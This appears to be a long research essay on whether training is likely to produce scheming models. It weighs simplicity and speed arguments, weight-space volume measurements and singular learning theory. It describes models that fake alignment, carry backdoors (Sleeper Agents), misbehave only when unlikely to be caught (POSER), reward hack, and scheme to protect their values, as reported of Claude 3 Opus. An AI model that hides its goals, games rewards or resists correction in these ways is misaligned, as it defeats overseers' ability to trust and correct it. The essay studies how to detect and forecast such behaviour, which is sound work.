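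### Assuming that the model can scheme

Byrnes points out that the argument compares only systems already able to plan and deceive. If planning and an understanding of training take 1,000 bits to specify, they divide the weights of both schemers and equally capable honest models by 2^1000, so the odds in the example remain 16 to one.

This cancellation covers only what both kinds of model need. Carlsmith points out that a schemer may need parameters for reasoning that an honest model never does, such as working out when to stop cooperating. Those parameters still count against schemers even if we assume that a model could scheme. If they take five bits, the odds fall from 16:1 in favour of schemers to 2:1 against them.

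The order in which a model acquires its abilities and its goal may also matter. In his talk, Hubinger considers a model that learns exactly the right goal before it understands that it is in training. Deception would then not improve its performance, so gradient descent would not push the model toward it. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely for complex goals, because early in training a rough goal works nearly as well as a perfect one and most of the gains come from understanding the world better. He is more optimistic about models trained only to predict text, because prediction is a simple goal that SGD might instil early. Carlsmith doesn't see why predicting the next word should be a much simpler goal than earning reward.

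### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to stop. Carlsmith compares this checking to looking for a safe moment to start a coup in a police state where the police keep staging fake opportunities. Lying also takes more effort than telling the truth, just as a murderer has to invent an alibi and keep it consistent while an innocent person only has to remember where they were.

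Carlsmith makes a rough estimate by imagining a network that performs at most 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If ten of those steps are used to decide to play along, scheming takes about 0.1% of the computation. By his more generous estimate, the simpler goal saves 0.0001% of the parameters. The first share is a thousand times the second, and Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably lose more from the extra reasoning than they gain from simpler goals.

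But a percentage of computation isn't equivalent to a percentage of parameters, so the comparison depends on how we convert one into the other. Suppose doubling the running time counts the same as one extra bit. Ten steps on top of 10,000 then add about 0.001 bits, and the schemers' advantage of 16 to one hardly changes. If every extra step counts as a whole bit, the odds become 64 to one against them. Carlsmith says his estimate may not hold for models that can reason about several things in parallel, or that can store a decision instead of recomputing it for every input. He suspects that both effects could be too small to notice next to the effects of ordinary choices, like when to stop training.

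Remembering the decision could even remove the scheming. If "do well in training" becomes a fixed habit, SGD might keep the habit and discard the distant goal that led to it. *The behavioral selection model* similarly argues that the parts of a schemer that would determine when it disobeys never affect its behaviour in training, so they may degrade and leave a model that just pursues reward.

Hubinger expects speed to matter less as networks grow, because a larger network has room for algorithms that need more computation. Developers could penalise computation, but according to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's talk, the resulting models would probably not perform well enough to compete.

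The Sleeper Agents experiments give some evidence on whether training removes deceptive reasoning that is already there. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave badly in response to a trigger, then put them through safety training. Hubinger reports that the deceptive reasoning disappeared from small models but not from large ones, and that training on adversarial examples made the reasoning more deceptive. This is evidence against the idea that the extra reasoning deception requires is enough for training to remove it. But as a critic objected, the researchers had put the behaviour there on purpose. Deception that a model arrives at by reasoning from some other goal may be easier or harder to remove, and the experiments don't show how often it would arise.

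### Whether a model has a slot for its goal

Bits count as free only if the rest of the model works equally well with whatever goal they specify. Carlsmith describes such a model as having a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", although he doesn't assume that real models look like this. Belrose and Pope use the term *goal realism* for the view that such a goal lies behind a model's behaviour and explains it. Their own view, which they call *goal reductionism*, is that talk of goals only summarises a model's habits.

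One of their reasons is that a slot is inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that an engine able to pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present goal, and can't take the shortcuts that a specialised system can. In the numerical example, if only 8 of the 256 long-term goals leave the model as competent as before, the total weight of schemers falls from 1/64 to 1/2,048, half that of the aligned model.

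Belrose and Pope also argue that even when a system has an explicit inner objective, the system as a whole may not pursue it. In a hospital planner, for example, a language model might propose many plans for an operation, and a classifier might pick the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, it will pick a plan that exploits an error in the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating. It won't pick a plot to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier was trained on ordinary plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give such a plot an extreme score. This argument is convincing for that planner, but less so for a system that predicts the consequences of its plans and scores those, since a plot that would prevent lawsuits could then score well.

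John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that training a system as a whole doesn't stop it from developing separate parts. Evolution, for example, selected whole organisms, and they became highly modular. He also pointed out that a reductionist could identify a goal with some mechanism inside the model instead of with its behaviour. Wentworth nevertheless thinks Belrose and Pope's conclusion is probably mostly true of language models, though false of humans.

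Belrose and Pope discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Where dots are usually flies, snapping at either brings in the same food. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no fact of the matter, and that selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That seems right for frogs in a pond. But if someone throws lead pellets, what sets off the snapping matters a great deal, whether or not we call it a goal. The worry about AI systems is that they will meet situations unlike their training.

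Rejecting the slot undermines Hubinger's arithmetic but leaves scheming possible, because scheming doesn't depend on goal realism. *The behavioral selection model* treats a motive as a way of predicting what a model will do, without claiming that the model contains a matching mechanism. A pattern of behaviour gains influence in training if it leads to actions that training rewards. Behaving as if one wanted long-term power can do this, and so can behaving as if one wanted reward or following a set of habits that each work in some situations.

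### Shallow and smooth functions

Belrose and Pope think the known biases of networks count against scheming. One of these is a bias towards *low-frequency* functions, whose output doesn't change abruptly. The models in the Sleeper Agents experiments learned to switch behavior on a cue, so the bias doesn't make a sudden betrayal impossible. But their training data included examples of the switch, and the bias probably matters most where the data don't specify the behavior.

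They also argue that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming involves. This argument was stronger when a model had to do all its reasoning inside the network before producing a word. A model that writes out its reasoning can use each step as input to the next, so a long chain doesn't require a deep network. Developers will also train models to get past this limit whether or not it discourages scheming, because many of the tasks they want done take long chains of reasoning. But a schemer that depends on written reasoning is easier to catch, because developers can read that reasoning.

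Belrose and Pope offer another parody, this time of simplicity arguments in general. In it, training should favour overfitting, because a network that overfits could output a constant on every new input, which is simpler than generalising. Hubinger's sketch avoids this conclusion because such a network still has to store the training answers, which makes the whole program long. The parody works better against arguments that compare only the simplicity of two goals and ignore the rest of the model.

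### The 0.1% forecast

Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% or less, and *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* also gives a low estimate. In *a dialogue on deceptive alignment risks*, from September 2024, a fictional sceptic says between 0.1% and 1% and an advocate says 40%. Carlsmith's 25% covers a narrower class of models, so it isn't directly comparable to a figure for AI systems in general. One commenter complained that Belrose and Pope hadn't defined "spontaneous emergence", and said that scheming comes in degrees.

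Evidence about real models has made that complaint more important. *The behavioral selection model* reports that Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, schemes to protect values related to animal welfare in some situations and values related to harmlessness in others, but rarely schemes in general. Anthropic did not intend the model to scheme. If the forecast covers any model that sometimes schemes without its developers intending it, then an event that Belrose and Pope considered nearly impossible has happened. That would favor a forecast of 25% over their forecast of 0.1% by a factor of 250.

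Claude 3 Opus is not a counterexample if the forecast covers only models that scheme consistently, in ordinary use, for a goal of their own that people would reject. Each capable model that doesn't scheme favors a forecast of 0.1% over one of 25% by a factor of only 1.3, so strong support for the lower forecast would require a long record of such models. The simplicity and speed arguments can't justify the lower forecast either, because small changes in the assumed penalty per bit or step change the odds by more than a factor of 1,000.

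The same observations also fit poorly with the view that schemers will have more or less arbitrary goals. Claude 3 Opus schemed for values close to the ones that developers try to teach, which fits the idea that training makes some goals easy to point to better than it fits a random draw from all long-term goals. Models that schemed in some situations also did so only rarely, whereas one would expect more frequent scheming if it were the default for any model able to do it.

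Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like *fitness-seeking*, or wanting to do well in training and evaluations for its own sake. *The behavioral selection model* mentions a model produced by Anthropic researchers that cared about *reward hacking* (earning reward in ways its developers didn't intend) when writing code, but behaved well in conversation. This would be surprising if a model had a single all-purpose goal slot. Fitness-seeking is a real danger, but Redwood considers it notably safer than classic scheming in many ways. It is also closer to what one would predict from the extra reasoning that scheming requires than from a count of goals, since a model that wants reward directly doesn't have to work out why reward is useful.

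A careful schemer would look much like a fitness-seeker, though, because both try to do well in training. *The behavioral selection model* describes a test that could help tell them apart, in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that only wants reward should accept, even though it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants to keep its influence after training has a reason to refuse, so that its goals stay hidden. An aligned model would also refuse, because the act is harmful.

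## Measuring how much weight space a behaviour fills

Measuring how much of weight space honest models and schemers fill would help settle the dispute over free bits. Nobody can do this for a whole class of models, but the method that Scherlis and Belrose used for Pythia 31M estimates the *local volume* of a single trained network. This is the size of the region around the network in weight space where behaviour stays nearly the same, measured by the probability distribution that sets the weights before training.

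Measuring with this distribution instead of ordinary volume avoids infinities like the endless strip that rescaling produces. A simpler case arises in a set of handwritten digits that Scherlis and Belrose used. Several pixels are blank in every image, so the weights applied to those pixels can take any value without changing the network's outputs.

### Outwards from one network

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. If the trained network gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, and a copy with altered weights gives it $q_i$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the copy from the original is

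$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two agree exactly, and the natural logarithm makes its unit the *nat*. Suppose the original gives two tokens a 50% chance each. A copy that gives them 57% and 43% is about 0.01 nats away. Scherlis and Belrose average the divergence over a sample of text and allow at most 0.01 nats. Their estimate then takes four steps:

1. Pick a random direction in weight space.
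2. Move the weights in that direction until the average divergence reaches 0.01 nats, and record the distance $r$.
3. Add up the probability that the starting distribution puts along this line, giving more weight to points further out, because a cone around the line widens with distance.
4. Repeat for many directions and take the average.

With ordinary volume in place of the starting distribution, the formula for a network with $n$ weights would be

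$$V = V_{\text{ball}} \times \text{average of } r^n$$

where $V_{\text{ball}}$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In two dimensions this is the familiar $\pi r^2$, averaged over directions.

The method counts only the points it can reach in a straight line without leaving the region. If the region bends, the estimate leaves out everything beyond the bend.

"Behaviour" here also means average behaviour on a particular sample. For Pythia 31M, the sample was 20 passages totalling 10,926 tokens. An average of 0.01 nats allows an enormous divergence of 10 nats on one token in 1,000. A copy that does something terrible in response to a rare cue could therefore count as behaving the same, and if the sample doesn't contain the cue, the measured divergence won't reflect that response at all.

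### Why most estimates are far too small

In a model with 31 million weights, doubling $r$ multiplies $r^n$ by about 10^9,300,000. The longest distances therefore dominate the average, but a random sample of directions will almost never include them.

To see why, suppose the region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, whose axes have radii $R_1$ to $R_n$. The distance to the edge in a direction with components $u_1$ to $u_n$ satisfies

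$$\frac{1}{r^2} = \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction has a small component along every axis, and each $u_i^2$ averages $1/n$. So $1/r^2$ is nearly always close to the average of the $1/R_i^2$, which means $r^2$ is close to the *harmonic mean* of the squared radii. But the volume of an ellipsoid is proportional to the product of its radii, so it depends on their *geometric mean*. The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, and a few short radii can make it much smaller.

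For example, suppose half the radii are 1 and the other half are 0.01. Their geometric mean is 0.1, but a typical random direction reaches the edge at a distance of 0.014, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 7 per dimension. That is an error of 850 orders of magnitude in 1,000 dimensions, and about 26 million orders of magnitude with 31 million weights.

The formula would give the right volume if we averaged over every direction. The missing volume lies in directions that point almost entirely along the long axes, and these directions are too rare to appear in any feasible sample. Estimating a lottery's average payout from a few hundred tickets has the same problem, because such a sample almost never includes the jackpot.

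Large overestimates are very unlikely. Scherlis and Belrose show that the chance of overestimating the volume by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most one in $10^m$. So if two versions of the method give different figures for the same network, the larger one is almost certainly more accurate.

They use this fact to test a correction called *preconditioning*, which chooses long directions more often and then adjusts the average to compensate. This amounts to changing the units of the axes before measuring. In the example, it means stretching every short axis tenfold and shrinking every long one tenfold. The total volume stays the same, but all the radii become 0.1, so any direction gives the right answer.

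In a real network, one first has to find the long directions. For a tiny network with 4,810 weights, Scherlis and Belrose could calculate the *Hessian*, the full table of second derivatives, which describes how the divergence curves in every direction. To their surprise, preconditioning with it did little better than no preconditioning. Using only the table's diagonal, which has one number per weight, worked much better. So did using the running record of squared slopes kept by Adam, a popular variant of SGD. This record takes little compute and scales to large models. It also raised the estimates for Pythia 31M, though Scherlis and Belrose still have no independent check on how close the result is to the true volume.

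### What the estimates show

The resulting probability for Pythia 31M is one in 10^360,000,000, which is equivalent to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per weight. That is suspiciously high, since 32 bits per weight are enough to store a network almost perfectly. Either the true volume is much larger than the estimate, or training moved many of the weights to values that the starting distribution hardly ever produces.

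Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute figures. The local volume of Pythia 31M dropped quickly at the start of training and then kept falling smoothly. This fits the idea that a network with a smaller volume has learned more, because it takes more bits to describe.

Scherlis and Belrose also trained image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, including one poisoned with an extra term in its loss, as Goldstein and colleagues had done. For much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume, probably because the extra term slowed its learning. At around 30,000 steps it began to overfit badly and its volume fell below the normal network's, and it ended training with the smaller volume. They found this difference even when they measured volume on ordinary training images, on which both networks behaved alike.

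Other experiments had similar results. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) compared normal and poisoned networks that read house numbers from photographs, and found that the regions around the normal networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found that adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the training data noticeably shrank the region.

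But a good network can fill a small volume. Fan and colleagues trained some networks on all 60,000 images in a standard set of handwritten digits, and others on only 1% of them. Both kinds fit the 1% well. When volume was measured by the loss on that 1%, the networks trained on all the images filled far less of weight space, yet they were much better at reading new digits. The more a network has learned, the less freely its weights can change. By the same reasoning, a model that had learned human values in detail might fill less space than one that had learned a crude substitute.

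Any trained language model fills a tiny share of weight space, whether it is aligned or misaligned, and the method is far too imprecise to show which of the two regions is larger. Carlsmith thought a schemer might save 50 bits, which corresponds to a difference in volume of only 15 orders of magnitude, while measurements of a single network in different random directions vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude.

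### How volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, asks a slightly different question. Instead of measuring the volume at one tolerance, it asks how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of the region near a trained network where the loss is within $c$ of its minimum. For small $c$, and leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

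$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}$$

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) named the exponent $\lambda$ the local learning coefficient in their paper *The Local Learning Coefficient*. It measures how complex a solution is. Halving an already small tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits to the number needed to specify the region.

The exponent $\lambda$ depends on how many directions are curved, meaning that the loss rises when the weights move that way. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and a loss of $(u+v)^2$. Raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so only one direction is curved. The region where the loss is below $c$ is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{c}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. The other two losses in the table come from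 Lau and colleagues.

| Loss | Where the loss is zero | $\lambda$ | Volume after cutting the tolerance a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $u^2 + v^2$ | At a single point | 1 | 1/100 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | Along a line | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| $u^2v^4$ | Along two crossing lines | 1/4 | About 1/3 |

If the loss rises quadratically in $k$ directions and stays flat in all the others, $\lambda$ is $k/2$. In a network with a million weights and 1,000 curved directions, cutting the tolerance a hundredfold shrinks the volume by 1,000 orders of magnitude. If all million directions were curved, it would shrink by a million orders of magnitude.

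An advantage of the exponent $\lambda$ over volume is that rescaling the weights doesn't change it. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. But two regions with the same exponent can differ in volume by any factor, and at the tolerances that matter in practice this factor may be more important than the exponent.

Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimated volume for Pythia 31M was proportional to the cutoff raised to the power $n/2$, where $n$ is the number of parameters, as if every direction were curved. Research on the local learning coefficient normally finds lower exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their use of KL divergence or of the starting distribution may explain the gap, but the sampling may also be responsible. For example, with the loss $(u+v)^2$ and a cutoff $c$, the distance to the edge is proportional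 to $\sqrt{c}$ along every line except the flat one. Squaring it gives an area proportional to $c$, so a few random lines would suggest an exponent of 1. The true exponent is 1/2, because most of the area lies close to the flat line, which a few random lines will miss.

The usual method for estimating $\lambda$ moves the weights at random near their trained values, while pulling them towards low loss, and records how much the loss rises on average. But Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, the standard settings move each weight by several times its typical size and change the model's predictions. When they kept the weights inside the region where predictions stay the same, the number of curved directions depended on how strict a standard they applied. The curvatures ranged from strong to weak, with no gap separating curved directions from flat ones.

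### Simple but misaligned solutions

Some proponents of singular learning theory think it gives a reason to worry about alignment. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) suppose that the data specify aligned behaviour perfectly, so that the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss. That solution may also be complicated, since human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A simpler, misaligned solution might have nearly as low a loss.

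They then consider an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over weights and updates it on $N$ examples. Write $\ell_A$ and $\lambda_A$ for the loss and exponent of the aligned solution, and $\ell_M$ and $\lambda_M$ for those of the misaligned one. Leaving out smaller terms, the log-odds in favour of the misaligned solution are

$$(\lambda_A - \lambda_M)\ln N \;-\; (\ell_M - \ell_A)\,N$$

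The first term favours simplicity and the second favours accuracy. The second grows faster, so with enough data the aligned solution becomes more probable. Suppose the aligned solution's exponent is higher by 100 and its loss is lower by 0.001 per example. The misaligned solution is then more probable until the learner has seen about 1.4 million examples. The odds are 10^166 to one in favour of the misaligned solution after one million examples, and 10^238 to one in favour of the aligned solution after two million.

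SGD can go through stages similar to those of a Bayesian learner, although it is not one. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in a large minority of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then learned to head for the corner and pick up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Stopping training in the second stage would have produced a mouse that headed for the corner wherever the cheese was. Over 25 runs, the average estimate of $\lambda$ rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

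This is good evidence that a simple, unintended goal can come first and persist for a long time. But the mouse stopped going to the corner because doing so earned less reward. A schemer can behave as well in training as an honest model. The second term in the formula is then zero, and more data only strengthens the preference for whichever solution is simpler. If the exponents differ by 1, a million examples give odds of a million to one, ignoring factors the formula leaves out. The theory does not determine whether the schemer or the honest model has the lower exponent. Elliott and colleagues suggest that acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for every environment, but they did not test this.

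### A test on misaligned models

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that local volume could help detect scheming. Small random changes to the weights might disrupt the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do. A schemer's behaviour should then change more than an honest model's, so the schemer would have a smaller local volume.

EleutherAI, where both of them worked, tested the idea on POSER, a collection of deliberately misaligned models and harmless ones. Clymer, Juang and Field built the collection for *Poser* (2024) by training 36 copies of a language model with 13 billion weights to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half of the copies always chose the harmless action. The others, which included "money maximizers" and "reward maximizers", misbehaved only when they were unlikely to get caught, such as when the scenario mentioned poor security. Pairing each harmless model with each misaligned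 one gives 324 pairs. The task is to find the misaligned model in each pair using only prompts to which both models give the same answer.

Clymer and colleagues added random noise to the activations of both models in each pair and picked the one that shifted more towards harmful actions. This identified the right model in 98% of pairs.

EleutherAI reproduced the effect of noise in the activations, but when it added noise to the weights, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones, so their local volumes were slightly larger on average. The difference was too small and inconsistent to separate the two groups well. Restricting the noise to the layer that Clymer and colleagues had used didn't help, and neither did using the same measure of change for both kinds of noise.

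The amount of noise may be part of the explanation. In EleutherAI's tests, activation noise distinguished the models only when it was strong. Local volume depends on changes small enough to keep behaviour nearly the same, so a hidden tendency that shows up only under heavy disturbance would not affect the volume much.

The result is evidence against the idea that scheming clearly affects local volume, but only for this kind of scheming. Clymer and colleagues trained each model on about 1,200 short examples, most of which stated whether anyone was watching. Deciding whether to misbehave took little reasoning, and the misaligned models did not seem to reach their answers in later layers than the harmless ones. The result might differ for a model that worked out a long-term plan on its own. The slightly larger volumes aren't evidence that training favours schemers, since the researchers chose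 which behaviour to train.

Local volume did no better at finding anomalous inputs. EleutherAI scored several methods by how often they ranked an anomalous input above a normal one, where guessing would score 0.5. The best methods based on activations scored about 0.75. A method that treated inputs with a small local volume as anomalous scored 0.38, and a more elaborate version scored 0.57.

An earlier experiment by EleutherAI had already cast doubt on local volume as a general measure of complexity. If the findings of *Neural Redshift* carried over, random networks with more layers or larger weights should compute more complex functions and so have smaller local volumes. The team varied the depth, the scale of the weights and the type of unit, with 100 random networks for each setting, and did not find this pattern. They then trained networks on addition in which the numbers wrap around,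 as on a clock. Volume generally fell during training, but networks with one type of unit had similar volumes to networks with another, even though one group learned to generalise more often. After the POSER test, EleutherAI stopped pursuing this research.

### From one network to a class

Even a perfect measurement of local volume would not give the share of models that are aligned, because it covers only the region around one network. Many other networks behave in exactly the same way. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) works through the simplest case, in which reordering a layer's hidden units along with their weights gives a different point in weight space but the same function. A layer with $d$ hidden units has $d!$ such orderings.

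The description of EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M* lists six layers, and the number of weights implies 1,024 hidden units in the main part of each. Reordering the hidden units within each layer gives about 10^15,800 exact copies of the model, all equally probable under the starting distribution. If the regions around these copies don't overlap, together they are about 10^15,800 times as large as the region around one copy, which only changes the exponent from 360,000,000 to about 359,984,000.

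Reordered copies don't affect the comparison between two models with the same architecture, because both have the same number of them. But the size of a class also depends on how many essentially different networks it contains. Suppose the region around a typical aligned network is 1,000 times as large as the region around a typical misaligned one, but there are a million times as many separate misaligned regions. The misaligned class is then 1,000 times as large overall, so comparing one typical network from each class would wrongly suggest that the aligned class is larger.

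Fan and colleagues may have seen something like this in two of their tasks, where networks trained on a small data set had smaller regions than networks trained on more data, even though both fit the small data set. They suggest that the small regions could be so numerous that together they fill more space than the large ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes a similar limit in singular learning theory, whose local version describes only the region around the trained network, although a Bayesian learner may spread its probability over many separate regions.

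Comparing the classes requires knowing the number of regions in each as well as their average size. So measuring volume does not replace the count in the counting argument, and nobody has a way to find all the regions for language models, let alone sort them into aligned and misaligned.

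## Whether training lands in regions in proportion to their volume

Even if we knew the size of every aligned and misaligned region of weight space, we would have only the measure ratio in the odds identity. To make a forecast, we would also need the preference ratio, which is close to 1 only if training tends to end in regions in proportion to their volume.

The *volume hypothesis* is that training finds networks that generalise mainly because they fill more of the low-loss part of weight space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines it as a claim about the space, that among networks that fit the training data, those that do well on new data fill a large volume. Forecasts about alignment also depend on whether training selects among fitting networks by volume. If it doesn't, training could produce schemers even if honest models filled most of the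 space, or the reverse.

### Strong and weak forms

In the strong form that Scherlis and Belrose describe, training is equivalent to Bayesian inference. The probability density of ending at the weights $\theta$ is then proportional to

$$\rho(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)}$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the initial weights and $L$ is the loss. Two settings with the same loss and the same initial density are equally likely, so one kind of low-loss solution can have an advantage over another only by taking up more room. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false of real networks. A variant of SGD that adds random noise to every step would satisfy it in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time.

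They find a weaker form, the basin volume hypothesis, more plausible. Under this hypothesis, training may be more likely to reach some points than others within a basin, but the odds between basins still follow their probabilities under the initial distribution. If "basin" means every starting point from which training reaches a given low-loss region, the hypothesis is true almost by definition. It is testable only if it is about the volume of the low-loss region itself.

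### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

The hypothesis grew out of the finding that random networks favour simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues supported their experiments with a result from information theory. Under fairly general conditions, the probability that random weights compute a function $f$ is at most

$$2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ approximates the description length of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network. This is only an upper limit, so a simple function could still be rare.

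The same paper shows how far volume alone could explain generalisation. Suppose a learner picks among the functions that fit $m$ training examples in proportion to their volume. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that random weights fit all the examples. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected error rate $\epsilon$ on new examples satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

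For example, suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no examples and $\delta = 1\%$. If random weights fit them all with probability $P(S) = 10^{-217}$, the error rate is at most 5%. If the network were equally likely to give every set of answers, $P(S)$ would be about $10^{-3010}$ and the limit would be 50%, no better than guessing. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied this to real training by assuming that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly".

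Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption by training the same network repeatedly. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset. They trained it a million times on 10,000 images, each time from a new random start, and stopped each run once the network got every training image right. They then recorded how it labelled 100 test images, counting each of the roughly 10^30 possible ways to label them as a different function.

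Drawing weights at random until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so the team estimated the result with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The estimated distribution over functions nearly matched the one SGD produced. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both. The probabilities of these functions under SGD and under random sampling typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although both were many orders of magnitude above the average of 10^−30. The mean error rate was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for random sampling. Other data sets, architectures and variants of SGD gave broadly similar results.

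The match was looser for less likely functions. The functions that both methods found had 99.96% of the probability under random sampling and 97.7% under SGD, which left 0.04% and 2.3% for all other functions. Relative to random sampling, SGD therefore favoured the other functions over the shared ones by a factor of about 60. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the shared functions had 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24% under SGD, and the factor rose to about 440. Both factors are rough, since they depend on the approximation and on finite samples.

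Mingard and colleagues suggest that differences in volume explain this pattern. When one function has vastly more volume than another, it would be surprising if training didn't find it more often. When the volumes are closer, the details of training can determine which function it finds. The differences in volume shrink with random labels and grow with more correctly labelled data, and SGD and random sampling agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

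In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and co-authors returned to the bias towards simple functions. As Pakman and colleagues summarise it, the probability of a function under random weights falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. Networks in a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, have a weaker bias and generalise worse. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the bias also changed how well the networks generalised. But a chaotic network may also train differently, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of volume from the effect of training.

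### Guess and check

Ping-yeh Chiang, Tom Goldstein and others named the volume hypothesis in 2022 and tested it without approximation. Their method, *guess and check*, draws random weights and keeps the network if it classifies every training image correctly. The networks it keeps are a fair sample of the fitting region, so any difference between them and networks trained with SGD must come from SGD. On very small tasks, the sampled networks did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks with a similar loss. Chiang's team concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture. *Neural Redshift* adds that the result holds with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

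Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. If random networks labelled images uniformly at random, fitting 16 images from two classes would take about 65,000 guesses, and fitting 32 would take about four billion. With ten classes, fitting 30 images would take about 10^30 guesses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang's team had unintentionally worsened SGD's results by drawing each initial weight uniformly from −1 to 1. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, SGD scored 83.6% on new images and guess and check scored 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD scored 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number never changes which digit the network picks.

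SGD does worse with large initial weights because they produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once every training image is on the right side of the boundary between the classes. The slope of the loss is then also close to zero, so training stops with the boundary still close to some images. With smaller initial weights, SGD continues to push the boundary away from those images.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks they had found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training improved nearly all of them. Peleg and Hein concluded that the networks that generalise best fill only a small part of the region that fits the training data, and that SGD finds them anyway.

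Some of the difference may arise because guess and check accepts any network with the right answers, while SGD continues to lower the loss even after the answers are right. In the earlier network with four functions, 75% of the random weights that give the right answer at $x = 0$ also behave well at $x = 1$. Among those that bring the loss close to zero, the figure is 84%, the same as for trained networks. But the lower loss can't be the whole explanation. When Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after a single pass through the data, its losses were comparable to those of the random networks (after correcting for the scale of the weights), and its networks still scored better than random networks with the same loss.

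Widening the networks improved SGD's accuracy but barely affected guess and check. Adding layers made guess and check worse and did not help SGD. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guess and check gets worse with width but better with depth. Both the proofs and the experiments show an advantage for gradient descent in wide networks, but their results on depth conflict.

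### Counting the networks that fit

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They used methods from molecular physics to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. On several tasks, the most common networks with a low training loss did at least as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and, in one example, disappeared once the network was wide enough.

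Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the conflict, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 images in these comparisons. Pakman's team studied image classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so a region's volume is the number of networks in it. Their base model has 75,958 weights, which gives about 10^22,866 possible networks. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes.

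To count the networks, they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which two physicists introduced in 2001. Suppose that for every network that gets 80% of the test images right, a million get 70% right. A random walk that flips a few weights at a time would spend almost all its time at 70%. The algorithm penalises the common levels until the walk visits every level equally often. The size of the penalty then shows how common each level is:

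1. Start with an estimate $g = 1$ for every combination of training accuracy and test accuracy.
2. Flip a few random weights and work out the new accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability $g_{\text{old}}/g_{\text{new}}$, or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor $f$, which makes later visits less likely. At first, $f$ is about 2.7.
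5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace $f$ by its square root and continue, until $f$ is almost exactly 1.

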